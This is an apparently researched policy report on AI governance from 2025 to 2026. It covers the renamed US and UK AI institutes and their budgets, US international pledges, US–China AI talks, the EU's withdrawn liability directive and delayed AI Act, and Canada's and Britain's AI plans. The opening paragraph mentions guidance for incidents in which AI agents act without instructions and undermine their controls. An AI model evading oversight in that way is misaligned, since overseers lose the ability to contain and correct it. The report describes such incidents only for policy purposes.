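NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and had more than 280 members by the end of 2024, also changed its name. In 2026, NIST announced that the consortium would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups. After Trump's order it became the NIST SI Consortium. One of its groups nevertheless works on monitoring and containing AI agents, and it commented on guidance that CAISSI wrote with two security agencies that autumn. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices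 for cases in which agents act without instructions and undermine the controls on them. The summer's incidents had by then made this behaviour a "demonstrable risk" too. One of the practices is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press found critics who feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, and others who hoped the centre would gain influence and perhaps money.

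The British institute is also close to the centre of government. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute has still kept publishing, so closeness to the head of government need not silence a testing body. The American arrangement is more worrying because one of the two officials now in charge had already told the centre to stop publishing.

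### Money and staff

Press estimates of the funding gap between the two institutes differ because they count American money differently. The Associated Press counts $10 million a year and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer adds half of a $10 million government loan that the American centre is spreading over two years, which makes $15 million, and says that the British institute has almost six times the funding. These figures imply similar British budgets of about $80 million and almost $90 million a year.

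| Source | US budget | UK budget as a multiple | Implied UK budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associated Press | $10 million | about 8 | about $80 million |
| Transformer | about $15 million | almost 6 | just under $90 million |

These estimates are inferred from rounded ratios, not taken from official British accounts, so they are rough, but they agree fairly well. The British institute probably has the equivalent of $80–90 million a year. Transformer also reports that it has more than three times as many staff as the American one.

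If the wiki's number for 2024 is right, Congress gave the American institute $10 million under Biden, when "safety" was in its name, and was still giving it $10 million two years later. The loan adds to this temporarily. Trump's administration inherited the shortage of money and did little to end it while models became much more capable and the centre's list of tasks grew. Some members of Congress want to raise the budget and establish the centre in statute.

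When Anthropic and OpenAI release new models, they publish documents describing how outsiders tested them. Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies or the government kept private. But it seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government forced the model offline in June, and Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on that decision.

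### The international network

The American institute also helped create the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The United States hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. The network continued after the change of president and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name NIST was using by spring 2026.

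The network's members have kept working on shared methods. In July 2025, the British institute published the results of a joint exercise in testing AI agents, covering topics such as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks (AISI). A year later, the network met in Seoul to work on best practice for evaluations. This work suits the new name, which describes a technical body. In Putnam's terms, a group that compares ways of measuring AI falls within more governments' win-sets than one that appears to call for safety rules. The US could stay in the network without seeming to endorse the kind of foreign regulation that CAISI is mandated to resist.

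The British and American institutes also still work together directly, under a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. Their joint study in July 2026 examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The study is solid evidence that the institutes still cooperate on Chinese models, but weaker evidence on whether Washington shares what it knows about American ones.

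Britain has meanwhile looked for more partners. After its institute tested Mythos in April 2026, the new technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from it. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) names France, Germany and Canada among the countries Britain planned to work with.

### What a new name tells a partner

The loss of "safety" from the institutes' names would have been a false warning to foreign officials about Britain and only a partly accurate one about the United States. The British institute dropped one subject and went on to publish widely. CAISI, the American institute, kept evaluating models and publishing results after its June 2025 renaming. It was in 2026, before the second renaming, that its director was removed, it was ordered to stop publishing, and it lost influence to other officials, all with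 no change in its written mandate.

The names partly reflect what each government wanted to be associated with. British researchers could tell from "security" that the institute would no longer fund work on bias, and American companies could tell from "innovation" that Lutnick did not want to regulate them. The names don't show how much money an institute has or whether it can publish a finding that embarrasses a minister. The American centre's troubles come closest to an implementation failure, because the programme formally continued while its leadership and its freedom to publish weakened. A partner could have foreseen this sooner by asking who had the power to stop the next report.

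## US international AI pledges before and after January 2025

Between November 2023 and November 2024, the Biden administration made at least seven promises about AI to other governments. The Trump administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn from any of them. Six were political commitments, which have no exit procedure. The seventh is a treaty the United States has signed but not ratified. To find out whether a promise still held, partners had to watch which meetings American officials attended and which later texts they signed.

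### The Bletchley and Seoul declarations

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The governments agreed that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop policies to address them, which could differ by country, and meet again. The declaration did not oblige any government to pass a law or test a model.

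At the next summit, in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which named innovation and inclusiveness as goals alongside safety and supported cooperation among AI safety institutes. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again including the United States but this time without China, made a more specific promise to work out the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks unless those risks were reduced. They hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit, in Paris.

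The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds. The American election cannot be the whole explanation, because 26 other countries had made the same promise and France, the host, had widened the agenda to investment, jobs and the environment. The institutes still cooperate through their network, which has replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement". Work also continued on the international AI safety report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries backed its 2026 edition, but the United States reportedly withheld its support.

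### Refusal in Paris, signature in New Delhi

The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

The US government published no detailed explanation, so the best guide to its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He said that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian governments on AI. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain signed separate summit texts on sustainability and cybersecurity,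 and denied that it was following the United States.

These objections were nearly opposite. Vance thought governments were worrying too much about the dangers of AI, while British officials wanted the declaration to cover one class of danger more fully. A partner who looked only at which countries signed would have missed this difference. Neither refusal broke an earlier promise, because nobody at Bletchley or Seoul had promised to sign later declarations.

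A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the United States signed the declaration, along with Britain, China and more than 80 other countries. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and endorsed several voluntary initiatives, but took on no concrete obligations. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration created no such governance. In Putnam's terms, the text was weak enough to fall within the win-set of a government that had refused to sign the Paris declaration. The United States had stayed in the series of summits that began at Bletchley, but by 2026 governments at the summits were being asked to do much less about catastrophic risk.

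### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The United States helped to negotiate it as one of 11 non-member countries. When the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, the first signatories were the United States, Britain, Israel, the EU and six smaller European countries (Irish Tech News).

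Each party may apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with them. Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the log of changes in the Dutch Treaty Database. American negotiators had reportedly pressed for this flexibility. If so, the other countries accepted a weaker text partly to keep the United States involved, and the United States has so far only signed the treaty.

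The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, for instance, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

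Bosnia and Herzegovina became the treaty's 18th signatory in December 2025 (CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention*), and Armenia and Albania signed in 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU appears to be the only party that has ratified it. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament voted 455 to 101 in favour, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty would still need four more ratifications, three of them from member countries.

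The United States is therefore not keeping the treaty out of force. An American ratification would count towards the five required ratifications but not towards the three. The delay is also not clear evidence that Trump's administration reversed Biden's commitment. Biden had less than five months left in office when his government signed, and he never sent the treaty to the Senate. Even the EU, which wanted the treaty, took 20 months. But Trump's administration has shown no interest in ratifying, and its officials' remarks in Paris and New Delhi make ratification unlikely. The US signature still stands and carries limited legal duties.

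### The military AI declarations

In 2023 the State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries eventually endorsed. They agreed that senior officials should oversee the most consequential military uses of AI, that systems should be rigorously tested, and that operators should be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The final version dropped a passage from the first draft on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous warfare did not in itself breach it.

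The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits began in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that included human control over nuclear weapons decisions. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, a set of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but neither the United States nor China did.

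In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. This fear is a reason for voluntary defection, and it may explain why support fell so far overall. It explains the American change less well, because China had already refused to sign in 2024, when the United States signed. The change of US government is the more obvious difference between the two summits, although tension between Washington and its European allies had also grown.

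The United States has not announced that it is leaving the 2023 declaration, but there is little public sign that it still promotes the declaration.

### Biden's promises with Xi Jinping

In November 2023, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials held only one round of these talks before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two leaders affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a joint document or agree on a way to verify compliance, but each government included the statement in its own published account of the meeting.

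The Lima statement had some support in Congress, which a month later passed a defence law setting out a similar principle for US nuclear forces. Trump could drop the understanding with Xi without telling anyone, but he would need Congress to change the law.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The US and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson called the session the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The earlier Geneva meeting had taken place outside that mechanism.

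Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements differed slightly. The US said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet again *by* November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), for Axios), while China said the next round would be *in* November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

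The incident channel was still mostly an idea. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would be on each end. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions and suggested that the November agenda include a common scale of risks, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them.

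Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. American policy still relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, so Washington could in good faith fail to pass on a warning because nobody had told it about the incident. Beijing might mistake that implementation failure for concealment.

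### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) tied this to Trump's upcoming visit to Shenzhen, where he was to meet Xi during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They met there on 19 November and discussed AI. China's account, summarised in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account by then.

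The leaders' meeting does not seem to have been the promised exchange. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news article, reports that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for 27 November and were preparing it as part of the trade talks. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November (财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)). Whether officials met on the 27th is unconfirmed. If they did not, Washington could still argue that the Shenzhen conversation satisfied its looser wording.

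The clearest result from Shenzhen was a new understanding on military AI, though the account of it comes mainly from one American minister, Bessent. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later described the agreement in the same interview as meaning that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second promise is narrower, because most military decisions are not major operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is vaguer than either of Bessent's versions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and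 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

Launching a nuclear weapon is a major military operation on any ordinary reading, so the Shenzhen understanding would cover what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima and much more. But it is less well documented than the Lima affirmation, for which both governments published the same specific wording in 2024. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen dealt with nuclear risks, and the passages quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) concern nuclear war and proliferation, not AI.

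On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

Some analysts doubt that Trump can keep his promises. Guo Shan, an economist interviewed in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks the Republican defeat in the midterms has left him less room to do so. That is a bigger problem for a tariff deal than for the AI dialogue, which needs no vote in Congress. Disputes over chips look like the more immediate threat. The Commerce Department tightened its controls on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The arrangement also depends heavily on the two leaders themselves. Trump told Xi that they would never have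 a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and he has two years left in office.

### How a promise lapses without a decision

The table gives the position of each Biden-era promise in December 2026. None of them shows a known formal withdrawal.

| Promise | Status | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Partly continued | The US still attends the summits, but reportedly did not back the 2026 scientific report |
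| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement, 2024 | Institute network continued, risk thresholds ignored | The network still meets; the Paris text had no thresholds |
| Talks on AI with China, agreed 2023 | Replaced | One round in 2024, then a new dialogue from September 2026 |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Probably ignored | No announced exit and little visible activity |
| REAIM blueprint on military AI, 2024 | Ignored | The US did not sign the 2026 text |
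| Council of Europe AI convention, signed 2024 | Ignored | No move to ratify |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Partly replaced | A broader but vaguer understanding in November 2026 |

Trump had to revoke Executive Order 14110 to stop it directing American agencies, whereas the Bletchley Declaration gave no one orders to revoke. If officials stop working on a political commitment, they miss no deadline and no court or treaty office responds. A new government therefore gains little by renouncing it, and doing so would annoy the other signatories and draw attention to a text that most voters have never heard of. Most of these texts are also vague enough for a government to claim that it still complies. An administration that tests models for cyber risks can say that it is building a "scientific understanding" of frontier AI, whatever it thinks of the summit where its predecessor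 used the phrase.

When the United States stops keeping a pledge without formally withdrawing, its partners get no notice period and may go on planning around the pledge. But they also benefit, because the United States can return more easily than it could after a formal exit. A future president could return to the Bletchley agenda without having to rejoin anything, and could send the Council of Europe's convention to the Senate on the basis of the 2024 signature.

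## The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive and delayed AI Act

American officials could let the Biden-era pledges lapse without taking any legal step, but the European Union has to reverse its commitments more openly. Its executive, the European Commission, publishes a notice when it withdraws a proposed law. Changing an existing law takes a vote of both the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the 27 member governments. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal on compensation for harm caused by AI. In 2026 Parliament and the Council postponed the most demanding part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission throughout.

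The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, and it is the main law through which the EU would carry out the Council of Europe's AI convention. However, neither the Act nor the AI Liability Directive was a promise to a foreign government.

### What the liability proposal would have changed

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the AI Act, which is meant to prevent harm but gives injured people no compensation. Under most national laws, a person seeking compensation has to prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage. The text of the proposal, the Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), explains that this can be very hard with AI because the claimant may have to show how a particular mistake led the system to a particular output.

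A hypothetical case shows what would have changed. A railway station uses a self-driving cleaning machine. Its instructions require the station's operator to recalibrate the camera every month so that the machine can detect people. The machine fails to stop for a passenger and breaks her leg. In this example, the machine counts as "high-risk", the category that the AI Act regulates most heavily.

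Without the directive, the passenger may never learn that the operator skipped the recalibrations, because the AI Act gives her no right to see the records. Even if she finds out, she still has to prove that the skipped recalibrations caused the machine's failure to stop. The operator can reply that the light was poor and that a freshly calibrated camera would have missed her too.

Under the directive, she would have first asked the operator for the records. If it refused, she could have asked a court for them, even before suing for damages, by presenting enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could have ordered the operator to disclose what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the operator disobeyed such an order after she sued, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

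Suppose the records show that nobody had recalibrated the camera for a year. The court would have presumed that this caused the machine's failure to stop if:

- the operator had broken a duty directly intended to prevent this sort of injury,
- the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the machine did, and
- the passenger had shown that the failure to stop caused her injury.

The operator could still have won by showing that the missed recalibrations could not have caused the accident. The presumption also would not have applied if the passenger could reasonably get enough evidence to prove the link herself.

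The proposal was cautious. The Commission kept the burden of proof on the claimant and left the question of strict liability (liability without fault), which Parliament had asked for in 2020, to a later review. The proposal also excluded harm done by a person acting on an AI system's advice. Cristina Frattone argues in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that this exclusion weakened the proposal considerably, since people may follow such advice without checking it.

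### From proposal to withdrawal

Parliament and the Council set the proposed directive aside until they had adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the Commission sent them an updated text. Little progress followed, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's official history of the file. A study for Parliament's legal affairs committee recommended a broader law that would cover all software. In December, committee members disagreed about whether the EU needed to harmonise this area of law. The Council had held only preliminary discussions.

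Even so, neither the Council nor Parliament had rejected the proposal. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing. Parliament's legal affairs committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, was aiming for a full Parliament vote in February 2026.

On 11 February 2025, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the Commission's reason as "No foreseeable agreement". The Commission added that it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach.

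In an advisory opinion, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* dates the opinion to 24 February, while the European Parliament dates it to May. Both dates are after the Commission's announcement, so the opinion cannot have prompted the decision, but it suggests that the proposal would have struggled to pass.

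The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October 2025, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Parliament or the Council could have challenged it in court, but Frattone expected judges to uphold a withdrawal that the Commission had adequately justified.

### Did American pressure cause it?

The Commission announced its plan on the second day of the Paris AI summit, where Vance criticised European regulation. Some suspected that it had given way to Washington. The EU denied this, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the aim was to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025). The denial proves little, because the Commission would probably have issued one even if it had given way.

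The dates are better evidence. The final notice withdraws about 30 proposals, the oldest from 2008, on subjects from fishing quotas to aviation. Officials can hardly have put together a list that long in response to a speech given the same day.

American pressure could also have built up gradually, since Trump had won his election three months earlier. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* mentions the election and pressure from large technology companies, but adds that the directive was "always on shaky ground" in Europe. Frattone likewise thinks American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects already looked poor before the summit.

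Voss blamed industry lobbyists, and a technology industry association welcomed the decision. The Commission was also divided. Virkkunen pushed strongly for withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was not fully invested in defending it, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*.

Vance's speech was therefore almost certainly not the cause. A general wish to avoid conflict with Washington may have contributed, but European politics alone can explain the decision. The committee was divided, the Council had barely started work on the proposal, and a powerful commissioner wanted it withdrawn. Still, "no foreseeable agreement" was the Commission's own forecast, made before either body had voted.

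### The revised Product Liability Directive as a partial substitute

In October 2024 the EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed together with the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product.

According to Frattone, it covers personal injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, violations of personality rights or damage to property used commercially. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale.

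The passenger in the station could sue the manufacturer under this directive if the camera was defective. If the only fault was the missed recalibration, she would have to sue the operator under national law, without the help that the withdrawn proposal would have given her. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an automated system would also have to rely on national law, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

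Observers disagree about who loses most from this gap. Peter Craddock, a lawyer, told IAPP that differences between national laws do not usually lead to massively different outcomes. The researcher Luca Nannini argues that 27 separate liability regimes burden European start-ups more than large foreign companies, which can afford the lawyers. Frattone thinks victims lose more than companies do, because the proposal changed only procedure and companies would have needed experts on each country's law anyway.

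In 2022, the Commission estimated that the proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. The Commission was assessing its own proposal, but the estimate fits poorly with Virkkunen's argument that withdrawing it would help European companies compete.

### The AI Act's new timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applications, were due to start in August 2026. They require companies to use good training data, allow human oversight and make their systems appropriately accurate and secure.

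On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these rules as part of a larger package on digital law. Parliament and the Council handled the AI part separately so that it could take effect before the original deadline (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They had expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over the AI Act's list of regulated products delayed them (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). They reached a political agreement on 7 May. Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied.

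The law firm Cooley sets out the old and new dates, and the table gives the main ones.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First set of banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
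| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education or policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

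The delay could be permanent for some systems. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, and the delay has moved that cut-off too. A company that launches a hiring tool in early 2027 can keep selling the same version after December 2027 without meeting the high-risk rules. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the launch. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

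The new bans are stricter for companies that supply AI systems than for the people who use them. A supplier breaks the law if its system is intended to make such images, or if the system foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to make such images.

The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It can now carry out inspections and impose continuing penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the EU had mainly wanted to please American AI developers, it would more likely have postponed the rules for general-purpose models, which place a heavy burden on those developers.

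### The arguments over the delay

The regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the delay to practical problems: the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. It also states that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing companies' costs.

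The wider argument was about competitiveness. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen had defended the AI Act as replacing 27 sets of safety rules with one, but added that "we have to cut red tape".

Companies lacked the standards that would have defined compliance, which made their duties hard to meet. The late national authorities are a weaker excuse for delay, because member governments were responsible for setting them up. That was an implementation failure, and the same governments then voted in the Council to postpone the rules.

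Because of the delay, people applying for jobs or university places must wait another 16 months for protection, and longer if the system used to assess them remains exempt. According to the regulation's preamble, its measures do not reduce the level of protection, but that is hard to reconcile with a larger group of exempt systems.

Companies may also gain little from the extension. White & Case advises that it does not materially reduce the work they have to do. Those that had prepared for August 2026 may conclude they should have waited. The Commission is supposed to have the standards and guidance ready in time, but if they are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

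### The political shift after the 2024 elections

Von der Leyen remained Commission President after the European elections of June 2024, but the elections strengthened the parties to the right of her own group, the conservative European People's Party (EPP). The EPP could now win some votes with their support instead of the Socialists'. The new Commission took office that December, with Virkkunen and McGrath in their posts. Its first work programme, "A Bolder, Simpler, Faster Union", included several initiatives to simplify EU rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

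The internal market committee's opinion on the liability proposal is one sign of the new alignment. According to Bird & Bird, the EPP rejected the proposal along with the liberal Renew group and the Patriots, a nationalist group formed after the elections. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who worked on the file, saw the withdrawal as a setback for Europe's influence on AI governance. The division did not follow party lines exactly, since Voss, the proposal's leading defender, belongs to the EPP.

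In Putnam's terms, the same leader now had a different supporting coalition, and laws that cut burdens on business were easier to pass than laws that added them. This explanation fits the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive better than the delay of the AI Act, because the missing standards would have been a problem for any majority.

### A dropped proposal and an amended law

The liability directive never became law, so withdrawing it broke no legal commitment. The withdrawal resembles an involuntary defection, except that the Commission predicted ratification would fail and gave up before a vote. Without a vote, outsiders cannot tell whether Parliament and the Council would have refused, or whether the Commission no longer wanted the directive and used them as an excuse. National governments that had waited for common EU rules now have to decide whether to write their own.

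The AI Act's delay differs from a failed ratification or a successor's cancellation because the institutions that made the law also amended it, through the ordinary legislative procedure. The change took eight months from proposal to entry into force, whereas Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. Other governments had advance notice and now have fixed dates to plan around, although EU lawmakers can still change those dates again before December 2027. The delay does not breach the Council of Europe's convention, because that treaty is not yet in force.

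## AI laws and budgets across changes of government in Canada, Britain and South Korea

In Canada, an AI bill died in January 2025 because the prime minister ended the session of Parliament for other reasons. The bill was never voted on or withdrawn, whereas the European Commission had to decide to withdraw its liability directive. In the same month, South Korea promulgated an AI law while its president was suspended from office, and his opponent's government later put it into effect. Britain changed its governing party in 2024 and its prime minister in 2026. Over that period, ministers cancelled AI spending, restored much of it, and promised a law that they have not introduced.

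These plans concerned domestic law and spending, but all three countries had joined the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024. Partners can judge how much to rely on a country's signature partly by what it does at home.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 (Attard-Frost, 2025, *The Death of Canada’s Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*). The bill would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Breaking its main rules could have cost a company C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

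AIDA was one of several acts in Bill C-27, which dealt mainly with privacy. Its inclusion surprised many people because the government had done little to consult industry or civil society beforehand. Mondaq's *The demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* lists this among the bill's problems. Two and a half years after the bill was introduced, a House of Commons committee was still going through it clause by clause.

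On 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had a new leader. The Governor General agreed to his request to prorogue Parliament until 24 March. This ended the session, and all pending bills died. To revive a bill, a government would have to reintroduce it and take it through three readings in each house, as the law firm Blakes explained in *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* (2025). Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March and called an election the day before Parliament was due to return. The Liberals won it on 28 April.

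The same party stayed in office, and Carney could have reintroduced all of C-27, but he brought back only the privacy part. His government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill would replace the same part of Canada's private-sector privacy law that C-27 would have replaced, and it contains no equivalent of AIDA.

Eleven days earlier, Carney had published a five-year national strategy, "AI for All", which is mainly about growth. Mondaq's legal analysis *Canada’s National AI Strategy* predicts "no near-term return to AIDA" and that Ottawa will deal with AI through privacy law, online safety, standards and procurement. Another, *A Framework Without A Rulebook*, places this approach closer to the American model than to the EU's. Critics told BetaKit that the strategy proposed no new rules on how companies use AI (*Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens*). Global News' *5 things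 missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts found it "very short on details".

The spending plans changed less than the regulation. Trudeau announced a C$2.4 billion AI package in April 2024, most of it for computing power. Carney's strategy contains C$2.3 billion in spending, according to *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026).

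Prorogation ended the AIDA bill by accident, and the new leader chose not to start again. Because AIDA had never become law, its loss was not a reversal by a successor. Still, a partner who expected a Canadian AI law if the Liberals won the election would have been wrong.

### Britain's computing projects

In 2023, Britain's Conservative government announced £800 million for an "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which would perform 10^18 calculations a second. It also announced £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a set of shared computers for AI researchers. Labour won the July 2024 election and shelved both projects in August. The university had reportedly already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

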